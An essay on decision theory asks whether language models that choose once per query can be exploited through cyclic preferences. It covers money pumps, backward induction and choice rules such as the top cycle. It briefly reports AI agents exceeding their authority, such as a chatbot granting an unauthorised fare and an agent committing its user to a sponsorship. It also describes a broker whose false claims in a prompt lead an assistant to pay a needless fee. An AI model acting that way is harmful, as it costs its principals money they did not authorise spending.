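# Can cyclic preferences be exploited in a system that gives one output per query?

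## Cyclic rankings and what it means to exploit them

A chooser has cyclic preferences if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Decision theory, which studies rational choice, has mostly treated such preferences as a defect. The best-known reason is the money-pump argument. A money pump is a series of trades that each look like an improvement at the time but together leave the chooser paying for something it could have kept for free.

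Language models now make many choices for people, such as grading essays, picking one of several drafts and buying goods. Some of these choices are cyclic, as when a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, though *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that cycles are rarer in more capable models. But much of this work consists of one query and one output, and a system that stops after one answer never enters a series of trades. Whether its cyclic ranking can harm anyone depends on what exploitation requires, so a few terms need defining first.

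A preference is a comparative evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that it is subjective: it belongs to some agent, who rates one item relative to another. Strict preference runs one way only, so nobody who prefers A to B also prefers B to A, and the smallest possible cycle therefore has three members. (The encyclopedia also counts circles in which some of the links are ties. In the cycles at issue here every link is a strict preference.)

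A money pump requires a system to have preferences only in a behavioural sense, in which it prefers A to B if it picks A, or picks A more often than not, when those are the two options. This is enough because a trade goes through once the system accepts it, whatever the reason. Philosophers disagree about whether a program can have preferences in a fuller sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who take preferences to be states of mind deny that it can, but they allow that a machine's behaviour may still be interpreted as choice that follows a ranking. Functionalists go further and ascribe preferences to anything with states that play the right part in producing behaviour. Economists already apply the behavioural sense to language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model must state its choice in a single token,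 the unit of text it produces at each step, its choices exactly follow a standard economic model in which each option has a score and a higher score means a higher chance of selection.

A menu is the set of options open at a given moment. A choice rule takes a menu and the pairwise preferences among its options, and returns the option chosen. With two options, the rule can return the preferred one. If the menu is A, B and C and the preferences among them form a cycle, every option loses to another, so the system needs a rule other than "choose the option that nothing beats". A one-shot chooser is a system that receives a query, returns one output, and carries nothing over to a later choice.

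### How sensible parts produce a cycle

Suppose a system has three candidate answers to a customer's question and judges them by accuracy, brevity and tone.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

The system prefers one answer to another if the first does better on at least two of the three criteria. A therefore beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and tone. Each row of the table is transitive, meaning that if it places one answer above a second and the second above a third, it places the first above the third. The preferences become cyclic only when the system combines the rows.

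Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the money-pump argument, traces this pattern to Condorcet, who described it in 1785 for voters under majority rule, and to May, who in 1954 gave a version with one person and three criteria. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) works through the same three rankings with raters in place of criteria. If each rater's verdict on a pair counts as plus one or minus one, the average margin is one third at every link of the cycle, so the margins can't be used to decide which link to discard.

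Real scores behave this way too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) takes published results for 23 language models on a test covering 57 subjects and treats each measure as one vote. On formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5, and Qwen1.5 more accurate than GPT-3.5 (0.65, 0.49 and 0.40). Qwen1.5 was the fastest of the three and GPT-4 the slowest. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest output and Qwen1.5 the longest. If faster and shorter count as better, then by majority GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. However, 23 models make 1,771 possible trios, and one cycle anywhere is enough for a subject to count, so this shows that cycles are easy to find in such data but not that most trios contain one.

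Gordienko and colleagues discuss one of the conditions that rule out majority cycles. It requires that the options can be arranged along a single line so that, on each criterion, the ranking falls away on either side of one best point. With three options, the condition is met when at least one of them never comes last. In the table above, A is last on brevity, B on tone and C on accuracy, so the condition is not met.

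Cycles can also arise from combining the rankings of different people rather than different criteria. Developers train many language models on human comparisons of pairs of responses, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the majority view can be cyclic even when every annotator is consistent. Similarly, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single model's apparent inconsistency may come from several coherent orderings that are mixed together when researchers pool its answers.

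A single person can also have cyclic preferences, even without a list of criteria. Gustafsson gives the example of someone choosing between coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar (A, B and C). They cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when they can't taste a difference they prefer less sugar for their health. So they prefer A to B and B to C. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer C to A because they have a sweet tooth.

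The example depends on a threshold, since small differences don't affect the drinker's preference until they add up to one the drinker notices. An automatic judge could easily have the same structure. It might treat two answers as equally accurate when their scores are close, and break such ties in favour of the shorter one. Given three answers, each slightly longer and slightly more accurate than the last, it would then prefer the short answer to the middle one and the middle one to the long one, but the long one to the short one, because the gap in accuracy between those two is large enough to count.

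### What counts as exploitation

The money-pump argument requires an option, usually written A− or "soured A", that is just like A but slightly worse in one respect the chooser cares about. The standard example is A minus a small fee, though a delay or a small loss of quality would also work. If the chooser prefers A to B by any margin, there should be some fee small enough that it still prefers A− to B. The argument also requires a holding, which is what the chooser, or whoever it acts for, has at a given moment and can trade away.

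In the sense that matters for the argument, a chooser is exploited when it ends with A−, could have kept A for free by turning down every offer, and knew the whole decision problem in advance, including which offers would come and in what order. Gustafsson uses these conditions to state the main assumption of money-pump arguments, that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. A chooser is exploitable if its preferences make it liable to end up in that position.

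Gustafsson's definition of exploitation is narrower than the everyday one. Suppose a chooser starts with A and ends with C−, which is C minus a fee. It prefers C to A, and if the fee was small it also prefers C− to A, so it has gained by its own ranking. Gustafsson does not count this as exploitation because the chooser has not paid for something it could have kept for free. The definition also excludes a case where a thief takes A and sells it back, because the chooser had no free way of keeping A, and even perfectly orderly preferences would not have avoided the fee.

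The requirement of advance knowledge separates exploitation from losing to someone better informed. A collector who sells a rare stamp for a few dollars to a dealer who knows its price loses money through ignorance, which a consistent ranking does not prevent. Differences in bargaining skill cause similar losses. In *Project Deal*, the AI developer Anthropic had its Claude models trade in a marketplace on behalf of its staff. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 participants had $100 each, and those whose agents ran on weaker models got worse prices without noticing. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise found that users with less capable agents face significant losses against stronger ones in simulated consumer markets. Neither result depends on cyclic preferences.

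Steering a system, by contrast, means determining which option it picks by controlling the menu or the order of comparison, whether or not anyone loses. With the three answers in the table, the system picks A if C is left off the menu, B if A is left off, and C if B is left off. A supplier whose text is answer B can therefore decide the outcome just by keeping A off the menu, even though the system pays no fee and trades nothing away.

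A system can be steered even if its preferences contain no cycles. A choice rule that ranks options by their average position across the criteria never produces a cycle, but Gordienko and colleagues found that adding an option can change how it orders the others. In a comparison of 15 models on a history test, Claude-3-Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When the researchers added a sixteenth model, Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others, Claude-3-Opus dropped below GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. Evidence that someone can steer a system is therefore not by itself evidence that its preferences are cyclic, let alone exploitable.

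Having inconsistent preferences is also different from being exploitable. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, describes the threat of the money pump as a common answer to why preferences should be acyclic. But the longstanding objections Levy reviews describe ways to escape the pump without changing the cyclic preferences. A chooser that refused all trades, or never met a trader, would be safe even though its ranking was still cyclic. Whether a cyclic ranking is a fault in itself is a separate question from whether it leads to any loss.

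### Who loses when the chooser is software

A person caught in a money pump loses their own money, but a language model owns nothing, so any fee is someone else's loss. That is usually the principal, the person or firm on whose behalf the system chooses. The term comes from agency law, which covers people who act for others. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain how that law keeps a human agent in check. If the principal allows $100 for a delivery and the agent spends $150 without authority, the agent may have to pay the $50 difference. Software cannot pay it, so the loss stays with some person or firm, and the threat of a penalty does not restrain the program.

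A system can have more than one principal. Anthropic uses the term for itself, the operators who build products on its models, and end users. Which principal loses money depends on the arrangement. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 at the user's expense. They also mention an airline's chatbot that authorised a lower fare than company policy allowed, and the airline would bear the cost of honouring that fare. According to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for users, users hand these agents authority to bind them, private information and a stake in the outcome.

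The law may still shift the cost to someone else afterwards. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers an agent that is given a general instruction to arrange meetings at Davos and commits its user to a five-figure sponsorship. It argues that the user's liability depends on whether the user controlled or knowingly approved that commitment, and that the provider may be liable instead.

Cyclic preferences can cause a loss without an adversary to collect it. Suppose a system repeatedly revises a draft, keeps each version it judges better than the last, and finally returns the draft it began with. The result is A−, the same text minus the computing time, and the loss falls on whoever pays for the compute.

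A money pump requires that A− be worse than A by the ranking the system applies. This condition is easy to overlook when the software does the ranking and the money belongs to someone else. Gustafsson notes that it is not irrational to lose money one does not care to have. If a shopping agent compares products by quality alone, fees do not affect its ranking, and it may drain its user's account even if that ranking contains no cycle. The user can rightly complain about the agent's bad instructions, but this loss is not the result of a money pump.

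### The disagreement

One side holds that a cyclic ranking is always a liability, because a trader who discovers it can turn it into a loss. Gustafsson argues that rationality should not depend on luck, so it is irrelevant how likely a chooser is to meet a money pump. The LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* notes that some defenders care little about actual losses and treat the possibility of exploitation as a sign of an underlying inconsistency. The other side holds that a one-shot chooser cannot be exploited, because it has no holding to trade and no series of offers to accept, and that a loss only another kind of system could suffer is no objection to this one. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) also questions whether exploitability proves irrationality at all. To some extent the two sides are answering different questions. Gustafsson says explicitly that the argument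 does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, but a firm deploying such a system would most want to know how likely those effects are.

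## How a money pump works and what can stop it

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example of a money pump in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955) and credited it to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. A head of department offers a Mr. S. three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C because in each case the higher rank matters more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs rank. The head of department charges him $25 to have B instead of C, and another $25 to have A instead of B. He then offers to arrange C, which Mr. S. prefers to A.

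Gustafsson retells the story with a dean who has three contracts on his desk. The new professor starts with contract A and pays $20 for each of three exchanges: A for C, C for B, and B for A. He ends up with A again and $60 less. Gustafsson says it is unclear whether the 1955 paper was meant to make this point about paying for what one already had. Its main objection was that whichever job Mr. S. picks, he prefers another. That objection is about a single choice and doesn't depend on bribes.

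### The standard pump and its conditions

The version that philosophers now treat as standard has one payment instead of three, because one is enough to make the argument. The chooser starts with A. A trader offers C for A, and the chooser accepts because it prefers C to A. The trader then offers B for C, and the chooser accepts because it prefers B to C. Finally, the trader offers A−, which is A minus a small fee, for B. The fee is small enough that the chooser still prefers A− to B, so it accepts. It now has A−, but it could have kept A by refusing the first offer.

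Nothing goes wrong in any one of these trades, since each gives the chooser something it prefers to what it had. The loss appears only when the three are put together, and they fit together only under certain conditions:

1. The chooser has a holding that carries over, so that what it gets in one trade is what it can give up in the next.
2. It makes several choices, in an order that someone else sets.
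3. It has something to pay with.
4. Its pairwise preferences stay fixed from the first offer to the last.
5. Its choice at each point depends only on what it can still reach, and not on what it passed up earlier. This assumption is called separability.

Without a holding that carries over (condition 1), the trader could not offer B for C, because the chooser would have no C to give. The order of the offers (condition 2) matters because the chooser would refuse an opening offer of B for A. If the trader offered A, A−, B and C together, the chooser would choose once from the whole menu and would have no reason to take A− when A was also available.

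Condition 3 requires a fee small enough to preserve the preference for A over B, but some goods do not come in small amounts. Gustafsson proposes using a lottery in these cases. If even the smallest coin is too high a price, the trader can charge it with some probability instead, so that only the chooser risks a loss.

Davidson and colleagues discussed a difficulty with condition 4. Because Mr. S. makes his choices one after another, each might come from an orderly ranking that he held only at that moment. They therefore suggested treating a preference as a lasting disposition, with particular choices as evidence for it. If Mr. S. turned out to have changed his mind about A and C along the way, they would reconsider their verdict that his ranking was irrational. Other philosophers have objected that a chooser must be free to revise its preferences once it sees where they lead. Gustafsson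 replies that a chooser that has to give up its cyclic preferences to escape the pump has conceded the argument against them. That reply is fair if the question is whether the cycle is rational, but a principal who only wants to keep the money can still be satisfied with the revision.

At the last offer, separability (condition 5) means that the chooser compares A− with B without considering that it once held A for free. If it did consider this, it might well refuse the offer.

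### Why foresight stops the standard pump

A chooser can meet all five conditions and still avoid the loss. In the standard pump, it judges each offer as if no other would follow, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. But exploitation, as defined earlier, requires the chooser to know the whole series of offers in advance, and a chooser that knows the series can consider later offers when judging the current one.

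The usual method is backward induction. The chooser predicts what it would do at the last offer, uses that prediction to work out what it would do at the offer before, and so on back to the present.

- At the third offer it would hold B and could have A−. It prefers A−, so it would accept.
- At the second offer it would hold C. Accepting would give it B, but it would then go on to trade B for A−. The real comparison is between C and A−, and it prefers C, so it would refuse.
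- At the first offer it holds A. Accepting gives it C, which it would then keep. It prefers C to A, so it accepts.

The chooser makes one trade, pays nothing and ends with C. (The second step assumes that a chooser that prefers C to A also prefers C to a slightly worse A. This does not follow automatically when preferences are cyclic, but Gustafsson considers it plausible.)

Planning does not stop a money pump if the chooser fails to predict its own later choices. Gustafsson describes a chooser that considers everything it could end up with, settles on B, and accepts the first two trades to get it. When the trader then offers A− for B, the chooser accepts, because it prefers A− to B and never considered whether it would keep B.

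The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz shows in *Money Pump with Foresight* that the protection extends to longer cycles and more rounds of trading if one refusal ends the offers. A chooser that uses backward induction knows where its first trade will lead. It makes that trade only if it prefers the final result to what it has now, so it can't end up with something it likes less.

### A trader who repeats the offer

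Rabinowicz then removes the proviso. In his modified pump, a persistent trader repeats any offer the chooser refuses. The trader makes three offers in all, and the chooser's final holding depends only on how many it accepts. It ends up with A if it accepts none, C if it accepts one, B if it accepts two, and A− if it accepts all three.

The chooser would accept the last offer whatever it held by then, because the offer is always for something it prefers and no offers follow. It would also accept the second offer. If it had accepted the first, it would finish with A− by accepting the second and B by refusing, and it prefers A− to B. If it had refused the first, it would finish with B by accepting the second and C by refusing, and it prefers B to C. Since it would accept both later offers either way, accepting the first offer leads to A− and refusing it leads to B. It prefers A−, so it accepts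 all three offers and ends up paying for what it started with.

Foresight doesn't protect the chooser here because refusing an offer no longer ends the series. A refusal only leaves the chooser one place further back in the cycle, with an option it likes less. Rabinowicz proves that this holds for any number of offers, as long as the fees never become large enough to reverse a preference.

This pump relies on backward induction, which requires the chooser to believe that it would act rationally at every point in the series, including points it could reach only by making a mistake. But someone who has just made a mistake has some reason to expect another. Gustafsson shows how this doubt can block the pump. Suppose the chooser thinks that accepting the first offer would be a mistake, and that it would then make more mistakes and finish with C. It still expects to finish with B if it refuses.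 Since it prefers B to C, it should refuse, so accepting would be a mistake, as it supposed. The doubt is consistent with the chooser's other beliefs. The chooser finishes with B, which it likes less than the A it started with, but it pays no fee.

Rabinowicz partly answered such worries by arguing that a chooser that starts out confident in its reasoning can treat a past slip as an isolated error if the series is short. That is reasonable for three offers, but it adds an assumption about the chooser's psychology, and the argument would be stronger without it.

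### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a design that does not need it. The chooser again starts with A, and the trader can again make up to three offers. This time the trader asks for money in the first offer, and accepting any offer ends the series. At node 1 (a node is a point where the chooser must choose), the trader offers A− for A, in effect asking for a small payment to go away. If the chooser refuses, the trader offers B for A at node 2. If it refuses again, the trader offers C for A at node 3.

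Backward induction starts from node 3:

| Node | Offer | Result of accepting | Predicted result of refusing | What the chooser would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C for A | C | A | Accept, because it prefers C to A |
| 2 | B for A | B | C, from node 3 | Accept, because it prefers B to C |
| 1 | A− for A | A− | B, from node 2 | Accept, because it prefers A− to B |

The chooser therefore pays at node 1, and the series ends. It knew from the start that it could keep A for free by refusing all three offers.

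The chooser in the Upfront Money Pump makes only one choice, at node 1. It pays there because of what it predicts it would do at nodes 2 and 3, which it never reaches. If the offer at node 1 were the only one, the chooser would compare A− with A and refuse, so this pump cannot exploit a chooser that has no later choices. The pump needs fewer actual trades than the standard one, but it still needs all five conditions. In particular, the chooser must expect to keep its holding if it refuses, to face further offers, and to judge those offers without regard to what it has already turned down.

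A myopic chooser is also safe from this pump. It already has A, so it refuses A− and then B, because it prefers A to both, and then takes C, which it prefers to A. So a myopic chooser loses money in the standard pump and does well in the upfront one, while a far-sighted chooser does the reverse. To profit from a cycle, a trader therefore has to know how the chooser reasons as well as what it prefers.

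The Upfront Money Pump needs weaker assumptions than the pump with repeated offers, because each move that is rational by backward induction ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz use this to argue by contradiction. Suppose that refusing at node 1 is rational. A chooser that reaches node 2 has then made no mistake, so it still reasons well and trusts its reasoning. Suppose that refusing at node 2 is rational too. The chooser would then reach node 3 with its reasoning intact and take C. But it prefers B to C, so refusing at node 2 was not rational, and a rational chooser would take B there. Refusing at node 1 therefore leads to B. Since the chooser prefers A− to B, refusing at node 1 was not rational either.

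This proof assumes only that the chooser stays rational, and keeps trusting its own rationality, at points it can reach without making a mistake. It assumes nothing about how a chooser behaves after an error. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that the same proof fails for the pump with repeated offers. In that pump, accepting the first offer leads to more offers, so the chooser has to predict what it would do after accepting in order to compare accepting with refusing. If accepting was a mistake, the weaker assumption gives the chooser no basis for that prediction.

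Rabinowicz came close to this design in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001). The chooser starts with A, and the trader offers to exchange A for B, then B for C, then C for A with a little money added. One refusal ends the series. The chooser would refuse the last exchange because it prefers C even to the improved A. It would therefore refuse to exchange B for C, and so would also refuse to exchange A for B. It keeps A and forgoes a sure gain, without needing to trust itself after a mistake. However, it doesn't pay for something it already has. The Upfront Money Pump turns the forgone gain into a loss by replacing the bonus at the end with a payment at the beginning.

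The trader can make the amount as large as it likes if the chooser's preferences do not depend on how much the chooser has already spent. Suppose the chooser will always pay one cent more to have A rather than B, B rather than C, or C rather than A. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a series in which the last offer is C for one cent, the offer before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to an opening offer of A for $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning as before, the chooser accepts the opening offer. The series contains one offer for every cent, so the chooser would have to work through its hypothetical choices at just over 100 million offers. The pump works in principle, but few real choosers could be caught by it in practice.

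Gustafsson accepts that paying at node 1 is rational given the chooser's preferences. The chooser knows that it would later trade A away, so buying A− is the best it can do. He criticizes the preferences themselves, since the only reason the chooser can't rely on itself to keep A is that its preferences are cyclic.

Two other designs try to avoid backward induction. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz discuss one by Tom Dougherty, in which the chooser starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The trader offers to let it swap a unit of A for a unit of C, a unit of C for a unit of B, and a unit of B plus a fee for a unit of A. The chooser prefers to make each swap whatever it does about the others, and if it makes all three, it ends up with its original goods, minus the fee. This works on both myopic and far-sighted choosers. However, the options must come in interchangeable units, and the chooser's preferences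 must not depend on how many of each it already has. Full professorships, for example, don't meet the second condition, because someone who holds one doesn't want another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that an early trade might affect how rationally the chooser handles later ones, and the design has to rule this out.

The other design, by John Cantwell, starts with a choice among three branches. The first leads to a choice between A− and B, the second to a choice between B− and C, and the third to a choice between C− and A. Whichever branch the chooser takes, it picks the soured option, even though the unsoured version was available on another branch. But a chooser that started with A may end up with C−, which does not count as exploitation, and the trader has had to give up C.

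### Refusing what is worse than something already passed up

Backward induction protects a chooser from some money pumps and exposes it to others. A chooser might do better by remembering the options it has passed up and refusing to trade for anything worse than one of them.

In the standard pump, the chooser trades A for C because it prefers C and has not yet passed anything up. When the trader then offers B for C, the chooser prefers B to C, but it refuses because it also prefers A to B and has already passed up A. It ends with C. Backward induction led to the same result, but this chooser did not have to look ahead. The rule also defeats the persistent trader, since the chooser refuses B however often the trader offers it.

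The Upfront Money Pump is a harder test because the request for money comes first, when the chooser has no history, so the chooser has to combine the rule with foresight. At node 3 it would refuse C, because it would have passed up B at node 2 and prefers B to C. At node 2 it would refuse B, because it would have passed up A− at node 1 and prefers A− to B. It can therefore predict that if it refuses at node 1, it will keep A. It prefers A to A−, so it refuses and pays nothing.

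The rule works by dropping separability. Suppose two choosers with the same cyclic preferences both hold C and are offered B. The one that began with C accepts, but the one that traded its way from A refuses, even though their options are the same. To behave like this, a chooser needs a record of what it has passed up. A system that carries nothing from one choice to the next can't keep such a record, but a language model may have one if the earlier offers are still in its context.

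The rule must restrict only trades and leave the chooser free to keep what it has. If it also covered keeping a holding, it would soon forbid everything, since every option in the cycle is worse than some other and a chooser could pass up all of them. With the rule limited to trades, the chooser stops trading before completing the cycle, and where it stops depends on where it began. With the trader's usual order of offers, a chooser that starts with A ends with C, one that starts with C ends with B, and one that starts with B ends with A. Whoever decides the starting point can therefore still steer the result, although nobody collects a fee.

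Gustafsson considers a related but forward-looking policy called self-regulation. A self-regulating chooser avoids, where it can, any move that might lead to a result it would not pick if it could choose directly among all the final results. Since it would never pick A− when A is also available, it refuses the opening offer in the Upfront Money Pump.

Gustafsson first replies that the proof by contradiction applies to this chooser too, so refusing the opening offer is still irrational. He reports that Arif Ahmed, who has defended cyclic preferences, answered that self-regulating choosers still avoid exploitation. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to whether the preferences are rational, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to use such a system.

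Gustafsson's second reply does concern losses. He describes a pump that involves chance. The chooser starts with a ticket that will turn into A, B or C with equal probability. The trader first offers to exchange it for a ticket on which all three prizes are slightly worse. If the chooser refuses, the draw takes place, and the trader then offers to exchange the prize it won for a twice-worsened version of the one it prefers to that prize. The chooser would accept. Refusing the first offer therefore amounts to holding a ticket for the three prizes made worse twice, while accepting gives the chooser a ticket for the prizes made worse only once. The original ticket is better than both, but the chooser predicts that it would not keep it. Self-regulation can't forbid both of the remaining possibilities, so the chooser accepts the first offer and ends up with a worse ticket than it started with.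 The rule about passed-up options gives no clear protection here either, because the chooser passed up a ticket, and a ranking of A, B and C does not settle how a ticket compares with a definite prize.

### Keeping to a plan

Resolute choice does protect the chooser in that case. A resolute chooser adopts a plan at the start and follows it even when it later prefers to deviate. With the ticket, it plans to refuse both offers and does so. In the Upfront Money Pump, it plans to keep A, so at node 3 it turns down C although it prefers C to A.

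A resolute chooser must pick a plan before it can keep to one. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, this means choosing among all the outcomes it could end up with. If its preferences are cyclic, then for each of those outcomes there is another it prefers. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the chooser still has some acceptable way to make that choice, and vicious if it has none. A resolute chooser with a benign cycle escapes the pump, because A− will not be among the acceptable options. If the cycle is vicious, the chooser has no justified plan to keep to.

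Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how a plan could bind a chooser and rejects all of them. On the most direct account, the chooser follows the plan against its own preference. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because the chooser's preferences are supposed to reflect everything it cares about. The plan made sense at node 1, where it saved the chooser from paying. By node 3 that risk is gone, and the alternative to following the plan is C, which the chooser prefers.

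Adopting the plan might change the chooser's preferences or make it unable to do anything else. If its preferences change, Gustafsson objects, as he does to revision in general, that the chooser has abandoned the cycle. He also argues that both proposals alter the problem, because the original pump has no option to bind oneself at node 1. One could add that option, but one could also attach a cost to it, and if the cost were high enough, the chooser would prefer not to bind itself and would face the original problem again.

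On two other accounts, the chooser cares about steadfastness. It may have a second-order preference for being the sort of chooser that keeps its plans. Gustafsson says that such a preference belongs with everything else the chooser cares about, so its options at node 3 are really "A, having kept to the plan" and "C, having abandoned it". It could prefer the first of these even though it prefers C to A. But Gustafsson sees no good reason for it to care about steadfastness. Its reasons for making the plan no longer apply at node 3, and having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it.

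He says the same about a chooser that hates being pumped. By the last offer of the standard pump, the chooser can no longer get A for free, so that lost chance is a sunk cost and should not affect the choice between A− and B. He also points out that there must be some limit on how finely outcomes are described. If "A− when I could have had A" may always count as a different outcome from A−, any sequence of choices can be made to look consistent.

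On the sixth, more modest account, the chooser keeps to its plan unless it prefers to leave it. This does not help with cyclic preferences, because the chooser does prefer to leave its plan at node 3.

Gustafsson's case is strongest against the idea that a perfectly rational chooser could keep its cyclic preferences and escape the pump by willpower. He does not show that a chooser that keeps to its plan loses money. One of his objections also has less force against software than against people. He argues from what planning feels like from the inside that a person who has made a plan can still break it. But a developer can often enforce a program's plan from outside, for example by blocking the purchase of an item that the program has just sold. In Gustafsson's terms this changes the decision problem, but a principal would want the developer to change it.

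Rabinowicz takes a position between the two sides. He accepts that resoluteness protects a chooser with a benign cycle and is good to have, but he denies that rationality requires it. In his view, whether a decision is rational depends on what the chooser believes and values at that moment. The ability to control one's future decisions varies from person to person and tends to weaken over longer periods. Someone who lacks it should take that into account when deciding what to do now, but lacking it does not make the decision irrational.

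To support this, Rabinowicz compares a person at different times with the members of a family. Suppose a couple own their property jointly and either of them may trade it. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, while the husband prefers B to C. If they start with A, the wife trades it for C, the husband trades C for B, and the wife pays to trade B for A. This is the standard pump, although neither of them has cyclic preferences and each trade was reasonable for the person who made it. Better coordination would have saved them the fee, but Rabinowicz does not think either was irrational. He takes the same view of a single person whose decisions at different times are poorly coordinated.

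The comparison works better for the lack of self-control than for the cycle. The husband and wife's sensible decisions can add up to a loss because the two disagree. A chooser with cyclic preferences has the same preferences at every node, so Gustafsson argues that we should expect its earlier and later selves to be able to cooperate. A similar problem arises with another of Rabinowicz's examples, a person who expects to be brainwashed into doubting something true. This person has good reason to distrust their future beliefs, so it would be odd to call the distrust irrational, but it allows a persistent bookmaker to sell them a set of bets that is certain to lose. Rabinowicz acknowledges that one can reject the parallel, because a chooser with cyclic preferences does not expect its preferences to get worse.

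He also sketches a compromise that he calls wise choice. The chooser picks the best of the plans that it expects it would carry out if it adopted them. It can plan to keep A in the Upfront Money Pump if it knows that it is resolute, but not if it knows that it would give in at node 3. How safe a cyclic chooser is then depends on how reliably it carries out its plans.

Rabinowicz and Gustafsson disagree about whether resolute choice changes the decision problem. Rabinowicz thinks it generally does not, because a person who has adopted a plan still faces a new decision at every step and could always depart from the plan. It would change the problem only if choosing the plan and carrying it out were a single decision, and he remarks that a resolute agent is not a robot. Some software does combine the two. If a program writes out its whole series of trades in one output, and another program executes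 them without querying it again, the first program has no later node at which its preferences could lead it to depart from the plan. It chooses once from A, A−, B and C, and its choice rule alone determines what it ends up with.

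## Choosing one option when every option is beaten by another

A system that picks the best of three draft replies receives the drafts, returns one and stops. The argument that nobody can exploit such a one-shot chooser, even if its preferences among the drafts are cyclic, has five premises:

1. The system faces one menu.
2. It returns one output.
3. It has no holding to trade away.
4. No further offers follow.
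5. It does not pick A− from a menu that also contains A.

The first four remove the series of trades that a money pump needs. The last needs stating because whether the system rejects A− depends on its choice rule, not just on its preference for A over A−. Every option in a cycle is beaten by another, so a rule that excluded every beaten option would exclude A, B and C as well as A−.

### Testing the premises

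A system that gives one output per query can still make a series of choices. Suppose a firm asks a model whether to sign a supply contract that lets the supplier propose substitutions every month. If the model says yes and the firm then asks it about each proposal, the model is choosing repeatedly. A system may also compare many candidates internally before it returns one, and so make a series of choices that its user never sees.

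Although software owns nothing, the person it acts for often already has one of the options. A single choice can still be safe in that case. Suppose a customer has phone plan A and asks an assistant to choose between keeping it for free, renewing it through a broker for a small fee (A−), and switching to plan B or plan C. The assistant makes the customer pay for something they already had only if it picks A−, so the choice is safe as long as it avoids A−.

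The premise about further offers must also rule out the chooser expecting them. In the Upfront Money Pump, the chooser pays at the first node because of what it expects to do at later ones. A one-shot chooser will face no later offers, but it might believe that it will. Suppose the assistant can only keep plan A or pay the fee, and the broker claims in the prompt that customers who refuse to pay will be offered B, and then C if they refuse B. An assistant that uses backward induction would expect to take B if it refused to pay. It prefers A− to B, so it would pay.

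If the broker was lying, the assistant did not know the real decision problem, so this is not exploitation in the sense defined earlier. But the customer has still lost the fee, partly because of the cycle. The same message would not make an assistant with an orderly ranking pay, because it would expect to end up with A or something better after refusing. The argument for immunity therefore requires both that no further offers will come and that the system expects none.

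### Four choice rules

A menu of A, A−, B and C tests whether a system would pick A− when it could have A. As in the money pump, we assume that the system prefers C to A− and A− to B.

| Option | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| A | A−, B | C |
| A− | B | A, C |
| B | C | A, A− |
| C | A, A− | B |

The simplest rule, which Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, is to choose an option that nothing else on the menu beats. The last column of the table has no empty cell, so every option is beaten and the rule permits none of them. A program usually has to return something, so in practice another rule would determine the output, perhaps an accidental one such as taking the first item on the list.

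The top-cycle rule is more permissive. The top cycle is the smallest group of options in which no member is beaten by anything outside the group. To find it here, start with A. C beats A, so C must be in the group. B beats C, so B must be too, and so must A−, which beats B. The group now contains the whole menu, so the rule permits A− even though A beats it directly. Thomas Schwartz proposed a rule of this kind in 1970, and Gustafsson points out that it has this result.

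A system that picked at random from the top cycle would choose A− one time in four. If its principal already had A, the system would then have paid for something the principal could have kept for free, even though it made only one choice and knew the full menu. A one-shot chooser that uses the top-cycle rule is therefore exploitable.

The loss can also be large. Suppose a trader puts every offer from the million-dollar version of the Upfront Money Pump on one menu and adds A for free. The chooser in that pump will always pay one cent more for an option it prefers, so each paid option beats the one that costs a cent less, and C for one cent beats free A. Free A in turn beats A for $1,000,000.02, so the top cycle contains the entire menu, and the rule permits choosing the most expensive option.

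The uncovered rule excludes A−. One option covers another if it beats that option and also beats everything that option beats. The rule permits any option that nothing covers. A covers A−, because A beats A− and also beats B, which is the only option A− beats. The other three are uncovered:

- Only C beats A, but C does not beat B, and A does.
- Only B beats C, but B does not beat A, and C does.
- A and A− both beat B, but neither of them beats C, and B does.

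The rule therefore permits A, B and C. It makes the cycle benign, in the sense used in *Money Pump with Foresight*, because the chooser has an acceptable way to choose among all the outcomes.

This result depends on the system preferring C to A−. If it preferred A− to C, then A− would beat both B and C, so A would no longer cover A− and the rule would permit it. Preferring A− to C would be odd for a chooser that prefers C to A, but a noisy automatic judge might do so. This cannot happen when a system combines several transitive rankings by majority and none of them puts A− above A. Any ranking that puts C above A then also puts C above A−, so a majority for C over A is also a majority for C over A−.

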